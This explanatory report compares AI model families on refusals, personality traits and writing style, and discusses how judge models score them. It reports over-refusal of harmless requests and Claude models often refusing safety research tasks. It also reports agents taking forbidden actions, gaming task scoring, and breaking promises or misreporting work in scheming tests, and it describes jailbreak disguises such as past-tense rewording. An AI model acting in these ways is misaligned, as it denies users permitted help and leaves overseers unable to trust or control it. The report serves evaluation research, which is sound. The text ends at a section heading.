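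Models from the same company also disagreed with one another, Claude models on 20,790 requests and OpenAI models on 26,295. Zhang and colleagues trace much of this to gaps and contradictions in the companies' written rules for their models. They tested this idea on OpenAI's public rulebook, the Model Spec, using three judge models that agreed with one another only moderately. All five OpenAI models broke the rules or left the judges unsure on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, compared with 5.1% of requests that divided the five models. The instruction to assume that users mean well, for example, conflicts with restrictions on risky information whenever a request could be either research or preparation for harm. Where the rules leave a choice open, a model's response depends on its habits, which can differ even between models trained on the same rules.

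### From full help to flat refusal

Zhang and colleagues also sorted answers to the high-disagreement requests by compliance. Their scale runs from doing what the user asks to refusing without elaboration. In between, the model declines but offers an alternative, or declines firmly and explains why.

Claude models refused potentially problematic requests most often, up to seven times as often as other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied less than 10% of the time. Claude usually explained its concerns and suggested another way to help, whereas o3 gave flat refusals most often. Which model looks most restrictive therefore depends on whether all refusals count or only flat ones.

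Refusals also varied by topic. Every model refused more often when a request involved a risk of child grooming. OpenAI's models gave more outright refusals on chemical risks, and Claude Opus 4 gave more on biological risks. Zhang and colleagues attribute Opus 4's biological refusals to a constitutional classifier, a safety filter that Anthropic deployed with the model, so some of Opus 4's apparent caution comes from the filter rather than the model. The filter also blocked a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology.

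The researchers also looked for outliers, which they defined as answers that differed by at least 4 points from those of nine or more of the other 11 models. Grok 4 had the most and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second most, for nearly opposite reasons. Grok 4 told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris, and both it and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a dark comedy routine about suicide and self-harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other Claude models declined to write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's dead father. Three Claude models, including 3.5 Sonnet, offered to teach a user how to write a number-sorting function for a programming assignment instead of simply providing it.

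This count is biased against companies with only one model in the study. If four models take the same position, none of them can differ from nine others, so a stance shared by all five Claude models could never count as an outlier. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each their company's only model, but Gemini had fewer outliers than Grok, so the method alone doesn't explain why Grok had the most.

Claude's caution has lessened in newer versions but hasn't disappeared. *aiXamine* (2026) compares models on four sets of requests that test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A higher score means fewer needless refusals:

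| Model | OKTest | OR-Bench | WildGuard | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 73.43 | 20.32 | 83.83 | 91.33 | 67.23 |
| Claude 4.5 | 91.43 | 80.74 | 76.31 | 80.89 | 82.34 |
| GPT-4o | 97.14 | 92.57 | 97.63 | 90.22 | 94.39 |
| GPT-5 | 96.84 | 65.88 | 95.26 | 93.50 | 87.87 |
| Gemini 3 | 98.86 | 91.21 | 98.76 | 88.89 | 94.43 |
| Grok 4.1 | 98.57 | 67.40 | 94.95 | 92.00 | 88.23 |

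The gap between Claude and GPT shrank from 27 points to under 6, partly because GPT-5 refused more than GPT-4o. Claude 4.5 scored lowest of the four newer models on three of the sets. But it did better than GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 on OR-Bench, so a study that used only that set would have found Claude less prone to needless refusals than either. Most of Claude's gain since version 3.5 also comes from OR-Bench, and its scores on WildGuard and XSTest fell.

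Refusals can hinder safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety research tasks.

### Ranking 144 traits by forced choice

Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) forced a stricter choice in *Same Voice, Different Lab*. A system prompt gave the target model two traits, such as "poetic" and "structured", and told it to adopt one without revealing which it had chosen. The model then answered a user's message, and a judge model, GLM-4.5 Air, decided which trait the answer showed. The researchers hoped to reduce bias by using a judge with little or no training as an assistant.

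Each model made 10,256 such choices among 144 traits, close to one for each of the 10,296 possible pairs. The researchers used the results to calculate each model's Elo score for each trait, with 1,000 as the neutral value. A high score for "poetic" means that the model chose it over most other traits. It doesn't mean that the model writes more poetically than a model with a lower score, and it doesn't show how either model writes when nobody asks it to pick a trait.

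The nine models made similar choices. Krishna and colleagues compared each pair of models' trait rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.763, and the closest pair was Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, at 0.906. "Structured", "systematic" and "precise" ranked near the top, and every model put "foolish" and "sycophantic" among its 15 least preferred traits.

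The models disagreed most about traits in the middle of the ranking. The standard deviation of a trait's rank across models averaged 9.2 for the top 20 traits, 22.5 for those ranked 51 to 100, and 15.7 for those ranked lower. "Poetic" varied most, at 36.8. Krishna and colleagues conclude that these middle traits give models their distinct personalities. The larger spread in the middle is partly arithmetic, since a trait with an average rank near 1 or 144 has little room to vary.

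All nine models preferred traits typical of an assistant, such as "methodical", to creative ones, such as "playful". Grok 4 Fast, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral came closest to neutral on the creative traits. GPT-5.1 gave them the lowest average Elo score, 757. A trait with that score would be chosen over a neutral one about 20% of the time.

By rank correlation, GPT-5.1 resembled Claude Haiku 4.5, a competitor of its own generation, more closely (0.906) than it resembled its predecessor, GPT-4o (0.831). From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th.

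To save money, Krishna and colleagues mostly tested cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Claude Opus 4.5, and assumed that the results would apply to the rest of each family. They justify this by saying that models in one family have similar capabilities and error rates across sizes, but that claim doesn't cover traits. They also used GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-5.2, which are different releases, not just different sizes.

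Some evidence suggests that models in the same family behave alike. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave nearly identical questionnaire profiles, and in *aiXamine* four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 4 to 122 billion parameters, all averaged between 78 and 80 on over-refusal. But Zhang and colleagues found strong disagreement between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 10,160 requests, between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 9,245, and between o3 and o4-mini on 21,953. When a user asked for code with "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the Rust programming language, larger models refused the request and smaller ones correctly treated it as harmless.

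Grok is the clearest exception. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), models rated the credibility of an ethnonationalist claim over 20 runs. Grok 4 Fast, the version in the Elo study, gave it an average of 70.0, and Grok 4 gave it 24.2. Small models can therefore stand in for large ones in only some families, so researchers have to check each case. The finding that Grok is relatively creative applies only to Grok 4 Fast until someone repeats it with a larger version.

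### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

The models differed most in how often they refused to answer factual questions without web access. Claude refused as many as 70%. In a test about real people, o3 and o4-mini refused almost ten times less often, and o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. In a second test, of short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers. The models may therefore have differed less in knowledge than in how readily they answered when they might be wrong. OpenAI notes that the models do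 very well on such questions when they can browse, so users of an app with web search would see a smaller difference.

Claude's caution also varied by subject and version. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 each refused 33% of history questions, but on music Sonnet 4 refused 81% and Opus 4 refused 62%. Sonnet 4 declined to say where a well-known YouTuber had married, citing privacy, while Opus 4 named the venue.

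OpenAI also tried to trick the models into helping with 60 forbidden requests, each disguised in about 20 ways. One disguise put the request in the past tense, asking how people used to promote racism instead of how to promote it. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini overall, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. The grader tended to mark blunt refusals correctly but count more nuanced ones as failures, and Claude gave more of the nuanced ones.

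*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary, reports that in Anthropic's half of the exercise, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI's o3 was not, and it behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. OpenAI's tests for scheming, in which agents could break promises or misreport their work, showed almost no difference between the companies, and each had one model among the best and another among the worst.

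OpenAI rightly warns against sweeping conclusions. Its testers developed many of the attacks against OpenAI's own models and then reused them on Claude, which may have different weaknesses. Each company also knew its own models better than the other's.

### Tests across developers in 2026

The two companies may repeat the exercise. The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* that they had come close to an agreement. Single organizations have also tested many companies' models. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released *Bloom*, an open-source tool that generates scenarios for a chosen behavior and measures how often it occurs, with results for 16 models. Anthropic (summer 2026) simulated situations in which agents might act against their users' wishes, using models from six developers. The models included at least six versions of Claude,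 three of Gemini and two of GPT, which is a better basis for comparing those families than one model each. Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi had only one model each.

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found one of the sharpest contrasts in compliance when they asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. The GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without jailbreaking. Gemini had become more compliant with these requests since the team's earlier test, so the contrast is partly recent. Gemini 3 also had the highest average compliance with harmless requests in the over-refusal table, which suggests a generally low threshold for helping.

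Agents can break rules without any user asking them to. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* compares the actions of 16 models with their own developers' usage policies. Claude Opus 4.8 took forbidden actions in 2% of cases and Grok 4.3 in 79%, and nine of the 16 models did so in most cases. Differences in how strict the policies are could explain part of the spread, but probably not the whole 77-point gap.

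*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a tracker by the safety company Gray Swan that measures over time how often agents game the scoring of a task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best results, which is a stronger sign of a difference between companies than the gap between these two models, since one is a flagship and the other a Flash model.

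### Grok on ten polarizing statements

xAI promoted Grok as less censored than its competitors, and many people expected its views to differ. Dolan (2025), in *Grok’s views mirror other top AI models despite “anti-woke” branding*, describes a test of this by Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia. Rayner gave ten statements to Grok-4, GPT-5, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Chat. They formed five opposing pairs, such as "The Earth is 6,000 years old" and a statement that it is about 4.5 billion years old. The prompt cast each model as an "evidence-focused assistant" and told it to argue that the statement was true, argue that it was false, or decline. The model also had to give evidence and a confidence score.

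No model declined, and all five reached the same verdict on nine of the ten statements. They differed on the claim that life arises quickly on Earth-like planets, which scientists haven't settled. Grok argued that human emissions are warming the planet and that Donald Trump is a chronic liar.

Rayner's test is good evidence that Grok 4 did not reject mainstream science, but much weaker evidence that the five models share the same values. Most of the statements had one answer with far better support, and Rayner prompted the models to follow the evidence. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests in which both sides had a legitimate claim, and on those Grok 4 differed from the other models most often. Rayner concedes that "woke" was a poor choice of word for his title, because the statements come closer to measuring where a model falls between liberal and conservative.

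*Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, written from OpenAI's side, also supports the idea that Claude and GPT, at least, overlap a good deal. ChatGPT and Claude gave more similar than different answers to prompts from a lecture on model rules. One exception was that ChatGPT was willing to mock a short, balding professor. Grok looks less like the others in *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, which relies on self-reports from 22 models about how they would want to be changed. All of them rejected clearly harmful changes, such as becoming deceptive. But the correlation between a change's fit with safety goals and a model's preference for it was 0.62 to 0.72 for Claude models and 0.037, effectively zero, for Grok 4.1.

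Grok's political answers have also changed with its updates. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) describes how The New York Times repeatedly gave Grok questions from an ideology survey. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had shifted more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues.

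The choice of version mattered at least as much. In November 2025, the month Dolan reported Rayner's result, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the ethnonationalist claim in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* an average credibility score of 74.8. With reasoning switched on, its score fell to 50.5, still higher than the scores from all the other companies' models, which were between 15 and 35. Grok 4, the version closest to the one Rayner tested, also scored the claim between 15 and 35.

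## Judge models that score tone and style

Two models can reach the same verdict on a statement, as Grok and its rivals mostly did in Rayner's test, and still sound quite different. A short program can measure some of the differences, such as length and formatting, but judging tone requires reading the responses. Few research teams can pay people to read tens of thousands of responses, so teams mostly use a judge model.

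### Counting words and formatting

Chatbots usually format text with Markdown, plain symbols that the app turns into a visual layout. Two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold, a hyphen at the start of a line makes a bullet point, and number signs make a heading. A program can find bold text, lists and headings by searching for these symbols, and emojis by searching for their character codes. It can count words even more easily. The same text always gives the same counts, and because the counts have a unit, readers can see how large a difference is, such as 300 words against 200.

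Researchers must still decide whether computer code counts as words, and whether to report the average length or the median, since a few very long answers can raise the average. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces can't compare the lengths of Chinese and English answers. Word counts also don't distinguish useful examples from repetition, and a program that counted exclamation marks to measure friendliness would score sarcastic exclamations as friendly.

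Judge models can score friendliness, but they are less consistent than a program even on features that a program could count. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, Findeis and colleagues scored Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.68 for bold and italic type, relative to GPT-4o. With an older and weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a smaller set of 333 comparisons, the score was only 0.28. The smaller sample probably explains little of the drop, so most of it must come from the change of judge, which would not affect a program that searches for asterisks. Both judges still ranked GPT-5.3-Chat lowest, Claude Opus 4.7 in the middle and Gemini highest.

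### Written scales and pairwise choices

In absolute scoring, the judge model scores one response on a written scale. A scale for friendliness might run from 1, "curt or cold", to 5, "consistently kind and welcoming". In pairwise choice, the judge picks the friendlier of two responses to the same prompt.

Findeis and colleagues argue that comparing two responses is often easier than scoring one on a scale. To score responses out of 5, the judge has to apply the same standard to thousands of them, and it normally sees each in a separate request with no memory of the others. In a pairwise comparison, it can judge the two responses against each other. The seven written descriptions that Zhang and colleagues gave their judge were another way to keep its standard consistent. Pairwise comparison can also separate models that get the same score. If a judge gives nearly every chatbot a 4 for politeness,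 it may still find one clearly more polite than another when it compares them directly.

Pairwise choice needs many more judgments, however. Ten models form 45 pairs, so 500 prompts would require 22,500 judgments for a single trait. Researchers can cut this to 5,000 by comparing each model with one common reference, but then they never compare the ten models directly with one another.

### How *Feedback Forensics* measures a trait

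Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o as the common reference. They hand-picked 500 English prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena between June and August 2024, leaving out offensive content and personal details. Four versions of Claude, three of GPT and three of Gemini answered the prompts, and the researchers paired each answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt. After dropping failed, refused and empty responses, they had 4,971 of a possible 5,000 pairs.

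The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the two responses in random order, labeled "Sample A" and "Sample B", without the models' names. It also received a list of traits, each worded as a rule for choosing a response, such as "has a friendlier tone". For each trait it answered A, B, both or none, where "none" meant that the trait didn't apply to the pair, as when neither response contained an emoji. The judge rated many traits in one request, which made the method cheap. All the new judgments for the paper's experiments cost slightly less than $150.

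The 40 traits come from earlier research, online discussions of chatbots and automatic searches for differences between models. They fall into five groups:

- Format, such as length, numbered lists and mathematical notation.
- Tone, such as politeness, optimism and casual language.
- Engagement and flattery, such as compliments on the user's question and closing questions.
- Safety and harm, such as refusals and offensive content.
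- Reasoning and justification, such as examples, references and admissions of uncertainty.

The researchers then calculated a score for each trait and model, which they call its strength. It combines Cohen's kappa with relevance, the share of pairs in which the judge made a clear choice:

relevance = pairs with a clear choice / all pairs

strength = κ × relevance

Suppose the judge compares 500 pairs for friendliness. It makes a clear choice in 400 of them and picks the target model in 300 of those. The observed agreement between "friendlier" and "written by the target model" is 300/400 = 0.75. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Relevance is 400/500 = 0.8, and strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

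With chance agreement fixed at 0.5, the formula reduces to something simpler. If the target model wins W pairs, the reference wins L and there are N pairs in all, then

strength = (W − L) / N

In the example, the target model showed the trait more in 60% of all pairs and the reference showed it more in 20%, so the strength is (300 − 100) / 500 = 0.4, a gap of 40 percentage points. Different splits can give the same strength. For example, a trait has a strength of 0.2 if it appears in only a fifth of pairs and the target model shows it more every time, or if it appears in every pair and the target shows it more in 60% of them. Readers can distinguish the rare but consistent trait from the common but slight one only by the relevance figure.

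The researchers included relevance because kappa alone can make rare traits look important. They also applied the formula to human votes, using the response a person preferred in place of the response the target model wrote. Among 10,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the judge found a difference in offensiveness in only 70 pairs. People mostly preferred the more offensive response in those pairs, so offensiveness had the highest kappa of all 40 traits, 0.74, but a strength of only 0.005. Structured formatting differed in 7,082 pairs and had the highest strength, 0.17.

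Findeis and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each score by drawing 10,000 random samples from the observed pairs and recalculating the score each time. They also tested whether each score could be due to chance. Testing 40 traits at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false positives on average even if the models were identical, so they used a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

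### Which traits separated GPT, Claude and Gemini

The paper's 2026 revision includes these scores for the newest version of each family in its main comparison. GPT-4o is at 0 on every row:

| Trait | GPT-5.3-Chat | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier | −0.58 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| More structured formatting | −0.47 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Numbered lists | −0.40 | −0.27 | 0.10 |
| More examples | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
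| Ends with a follow-up question | 0.16 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| More casual language | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| More formal language | −0.43 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| More confident statements | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| More humor | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| More emojis | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.3-Chat wrote briefly and informally, with little formatting. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote long, structured, confident-sounding answers that rarely ended on a question. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote answers about as long as GPT-4o's but with more formatting, and was the most likely of the three to end on a question. The three models differed little in their use of emojis and humor. Claude's emojis stood out in the single HTTP example, but across 500 prompts they were too rare to matter much.

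Some of these contrasts hold for whole families. The three Gemini versions scored between 0.38 and 0.74 for length, while no Claude or GPT version scored above 0.23. The Gemini versions also used more structured formatting, more numbered lists and more examples than any of the other seven models, and they asked fewer follow-up questions. All five contrasts remained when the researchers repeated the judgments with Claude Haiku 4.5, though the difference in follow-up questions was very small.

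For confidence, however, the top-ranked models depended on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, all three Gemini versions made more confident statements than any other model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1-Chat came first. The claim that Gemini sounds more confident therefore rests on one judge's ratings, and I would not treat it as established.

Length also doesn't separate Claude from GPT. GPT-5-Chat wrote more than every Claude version, but the next two GPT versions wrote less than every Claude version. Which family seems wordier therefore depends on whether a user compares Claude with GPT-5-Chat or GPT-5.3-Chat.

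Some of the 40 scores are correlated, so they are not all independent findings. "More verbose" and "more concise" are near opposites, so one score largely repeats the other. In the Chatbot Arena data, the judge also tended to score the same responses highly for factual correctness, structured formatting, length, examples and confidence. Findeis and colleagues think such links are often real but that the judge may exaggerate them. Gemini's high scores for length, formatting, lists and examples may therefore all reflect one tendency to write thorough, organized answers.

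People have tended to reward that habit. Chatbot Arena voters favored longer responses with a strength of 0.16, almost as much as they favored structured formatting. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several people and an AI judged the same pairs, the preference for length was stronger, at 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert votes, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert votes, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules than experts do.

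People's preferences also varied with the topic. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about controversial subjects and values, voters favored formal language (0.17) and politeness (0.15), which barely correlated with votes in Chatbot Arena (0.03 and 0.01). These are correlations, and voters who picked a longer response may have done so because it was more useful. Companies that train models on such votes could still unintentionally make them wordier, though the short answers of GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat show that this isn't inevitable.

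### Discovering traits instead of listing them

A list of 40 traits can miss whatever its authors didn't think of. VibeCheck (Dunlap et al., current version 2025) instead uses a language model to find "vibes", which it defines as axes along which two texts can differ in a way that people can perceive. The language model reads a batch of response pairs and proposes axes, each with a low and a high end. The program merges near-duplicates, and a judge model scores every pair on each remaining axis. A statistical model then estimates how much each axis helps predict which model wrote a response, or which response people preferred.

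Findeis and colleagues ran VibeCheck on 1,000 pairs from MultiPref, and its axes included traits missing from their own list, such as completeness and technical complexity. But the axes changed between a run with expert votes and a run with non-expert votes. The expert run produced "Clarity and Structure" and "Depth of Content", while the non-expert run produced "Clarity", "Structure" and "Content Depth". "Depth of Content" and "Content Depth" are presumably the same trait. Deciding whether "Clarity and Structure" matches "Clarity", "Structure" or both is harder and can't be done by calculation.

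VibeCheck is difficult to use for comparing model families because it handles only two models at a time. Findeis and colleagues needed three runs to compare GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-4o, and the runs produced 21 traits under 19 different names. VibeCheck also standardizes its coefficients within each run, so equally large coefficients from different runs don't mean the same thing.

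The researchers also gave VibeCheck ten of their own traits and turned discovery off. The two tools agreed on the direction of eight traits, but not on length. *Feedback Forensics* found that the expert voters preferred wordier responses (0.23), while VibeCheck found no preference (about 0). This gap is surprising for a trait so easy to see, and the researchers don't explain it. An independent comparison might produce better results for VibeCheck, since the researchers were comparing it with their own tool and let it run only one round of discovery.

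The two approaches work best in sequence. A discovery tool can find candidate traits in a sample of responses, and researchers can then standardize the wording of the useful ones and measure every model on them. Findeis and colleagues did roughly this when they added traits from VibeCheck to their list of 40.

### Prompts that contain a false claim

Even with a perfect list, a judge model can't detect a trait if the prompts give models no occasion to show it. All ten models in *Feedback Forensics* scored between −0.02 and 0.01 for agreeing with a user who is wrong. Most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe or code don't include a false claim, so those scores reveal little about how the models respond to one.

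*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) uses 21 prompts in four categories: reasoning about how the world works, abstract reasoning, bias and personality, and consistency between different wordings of a question. In one prompt, the user states as common knowledge that the Earth is flat and asks for help planning a drone flight from the North Pole to the "ice wall" of Antarctica. This tests whether the model corrects the user or starts planning the route.

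The researchers gave the prompts to 18 models, nine large and nine mid-range. Claude Opus 4.1 scored each response against a written scale for that type of prompt and gave a reason for its score. The researchers then rescaled the scores in each category to run from 0 to 1. This scoring is absolute, so it doesn't require a reference model.

The large models scored similarly on abstract reasoning but differed widely in how well they resisted false claims. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 1.00, meaning full resistance, and Grok 4 scored 0.25. Consistency across different wordings of the same question ranged from 0.50 to 1.00. For example, the researchers asked what factors contributed to the decline of the Roman Empire and then asked for the main reasons it fell.

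The gap between 0.25 and 1.00 is large but rests on little evidence. The 21 prompts covered all four categories, so only a few can have tested resistance to false claims, and one bad answer could have lowered a score a lot. Claude Opus 4.1 also judged its own answers, so another judge needs to confirm its perfect score. Self-judging doesn't affect Llama's perfect score or Grok's low one, though Grok's could be too low if Claude is harsher on competitors.

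Pei and colleagues conclude that such differences result from deliberate choices by the developers, but their data show only that the models differ. Training can also produce traits nobody wanted, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. The researchers' claim that training after pretraining matters is better supported. When they tried the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which had no instruction tuning, it couldn't follow the prompts well enough to take part.

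For style, the researchers gave each model a four-letter personality type. Eleven of the 18 came out as ISTJ and five as ESTJ, labels for people who are factual, logical and organized. The types do little to distinguish families. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were both ISTJ, but so were models from Alibaba, Mistral and Huawei, while the two models tested under the Llama name got different types, ISFJ and ESTJ. Pei and colleagues suggest that training rewards clear, logical and decisive answers, which would push all models towards the same type. That is plausible and fits the similar profiles models give themselves on questionnaires, but almost any competent chatbot answer may also look factual and organized to a judge.

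The researchers, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei, submitted the study to a conference that required an AI as a primary author. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the experimental design, data analysis and writing under their guidance, and was one of the 18 models they tested. The 18 also included two of Huawei's own Pangu models. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a replication by researchers with no model in the comparison would be more useful than usual.

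### What a relative score leaves out

A strength near 0 in *Feedback Forensics* can mean that neither model shows the trait, that both show it equally, or that each shows it more in half the pairs. All ten models scored between −0.01 and 0.02 for refusals, probably because the prompts gave them little cause to refuse. The researchers had removed offensive prompts, and they dropped only 29 of the 5,000 pairs for failed, refused or empty responses. Zhang and colleagues used much more contentious requests and found large differences in refusals. Both results can be right, but the first alone would suggest that the families refuse equally often.

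Relative scores also omit the size of a difference. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick's score of 0.97 for wordiness doesn't mean that its answers were 97% longer than the public version's. An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. GPT-4o answers five prompts with 200 words each, and a judge always picks the longer response as wordier:

| Model (invented) | Words in each answer | Average | Pairs won | Strength |
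|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 210, 210, 210, 210, 210 | 210 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 190, 190, 190, 190, 1,240 | 400 | 1 of 5 | −0.6 |

Model A gets the highest possible score for being 5% longer, while Model B writes twice as many words as GPT-4o overall and still counts as the terser model. A word count fixes this problem for length, but there is no similar count for friendliness, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 0.14 reflects slightly kinder wording or a large change in a minority of answers.

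Absolute scoring can reveal a trait that all models share. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used it to examine how ten models treat people in simulated conversations. They collected 809 criteria from 26 earlier benchmarks. Each criterion describes a behavior observable in a conversation and classifies it as desirable or undesirable. A judge model decided whether the behavior occurred. The 48,540 conversations average six for each combination of model and criterion.

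The models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. They were weakest at supporting users' learning and skills, where the figures fell to 45.9% and 16.3%. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe this as a common weakness. A pairwise comparison could easily have missed it, because if two models both do a student's homework, neither supports learning more than the other.

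The ten models differed far more in avoiding undesirable behavior, where the best and worst were 38.6 percentage points apart, than in showing desirable behavior, where the gap was 15.9 points. A single overall score would obscure this difference. The models' ranking changed with the benchmark, the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each criterion, so which model is "best for people" depends partly on the scorer's choices.

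Absolute scores depend on how strict the criteria are. A figure of 16.3% may mean that the models do badly at protecting users' learning, or that ordinary help counts as harm under the criteria. Pairwise comparison largely avoids this problem because a strict standard applies equally to both responses. A study that used both methods on the same responses could show what the models have in common as well as how they differ.

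## How well judge models agree with each other and with people

If a judge model scores one chatbot as more casual than another, the difference may come from the chatbots or from what that judge counts as casual. A second judge can help show which. Findeis and colleagues repeated their main comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two judges agreed closely on some traits and hardly at all on others.

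### One model, two judges

The first two columns of figures below are scores for GPT-5.1-Chat relative to GPT-4o. The last column gives the largest gap between the two judges on any of the ten target models.

| Trait | Gemini judge | Claude judge | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0.10 |
| Compliments the user's question | −0.10 | −0.13 | 0.11 |
| More bold and italic type | −0.50 | −0.64 | 0.24 |
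| More structured formatting | −0.63 | −0.64 | 0.28 |
| Friendlier tone | −0.18 | −0.17 | 0.31 |
| More humor | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| More confident statements | −0.12 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| More casual language | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| More polite | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.69 |

The Gemini judge rates GPT-5.1-Chat about as casual as GPT-4o, while the Claude judge rates it far more casual. Their scores for the model's confidence have opposite signs and imply opposite trends within the family. From GPT-5-Chat to GPT-5.1-Chat, confidence fell from 0.13 to −0.12 with the Gemini judge and rose from −0.18 to 0.44 with the Claude judge.

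These gaps may arise because the judges differ on when a trait applies. Both rated GPT-5.1-Chat less formal than GPT-4o (−0.39 and −0.67). But a judge can rate a response less formal and still answer "none" when asked which of the two is more casual, and every "none" pulls the score towards 0. Favoritism towards a judge's own model family can't easily explain the gaps, because neither judge comes from OpenAI. Findeis and colleagues replaced the casual language trait in their main chart of changes over time after seeing how much the judges disagreed about the GPT models.

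The judges agree best on features that a reader can point to in the text, such as length, compliments and closing questions. They agree least on politeness, casual language, confidence and creativity. Agreement also depends on wording. The largest gap was 0.10 for "more verbose" but 0.33 for "more concise", perhaps because a judge can read "concise" as free of padding rather than just short.

The two judges disagreed about the size of an effect much more often than about its direction. They found statistically significant effects in opposite directions for only about seven of the 400 combinations of model and trait. They also ranked the ten models similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.83 across traits. Even if the judges had agreed perfectly, random variation would have limited this correlation to about 0.93.

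The Gemini and Claude judges both rated GPT-5.3-Chat friendlier than Claude Opus 4.7 by about 0.15, but they disagreed on how either model compares with GPT-4o. Relative to GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Chat scored 0.14 with the Gemini judge and 0.44 with the Claude judge, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.01 and 0.29. The judges agreed less on humor. The Gemini judge found almost no difference between GPT-4o and the newest GPT, Claude and Gemini models, whereas the Claude judge rated all three clearly funnier than GPT-4o, with scores from 0.32 to 0.46.

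### Human labels for ten traits

Two judge models can agree and both be wrong, so researchers also compare them with people. For *Feedback Forensics*, two team members labeled 101 pairs of responses by hand for ten traits, without seeing any judge's answers. For each trait, they decided whether it applied to a pair and, if so, which response showed it more.

Findeis and colleagues compared these labels with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked once per pair, as in their main experiments. On average, Gemini picked the same response as the people 88% of the time and agreed with them on whether the trait applied 80% of the time. The two people agreed with each other at similar rates, 88% and 82%.

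Agreement between the judge and people varied widely by trait. The judge picked the same response as the people 95% of the time for length, 89% for structured formatting, 87% for politeness and 84% for confidence, but only 64% for factual correctness, where guessing would give 50%. It matched them perfectly on refusals and closing questions, but both were rare in the sample, and some of the study's figures are based on three pairs or fewer.

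These figures somewhat overstate how well the judge agrees with people. Where the two people picked opposite responses, the researchers recorded the trait as not applying, so the most contested pairs could not count against the judge's choices. A stricter rule would have lowered the figure for confidence the most. When both people thought that confidence applied, they picked the same response only 67% of the time (κ = 0.40), compared with 89% for length. Since two colleagues on the same project often disagreed about which answer sounded more confident, it is less surprising that two judge models do too.

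We can't tell from the human labels which judge is right about GPT-5.1-Chat, because casual language was not one of the ten traits and the researchers did not compare Claude Haiku 4.5 with people.

### Three judges of compliance

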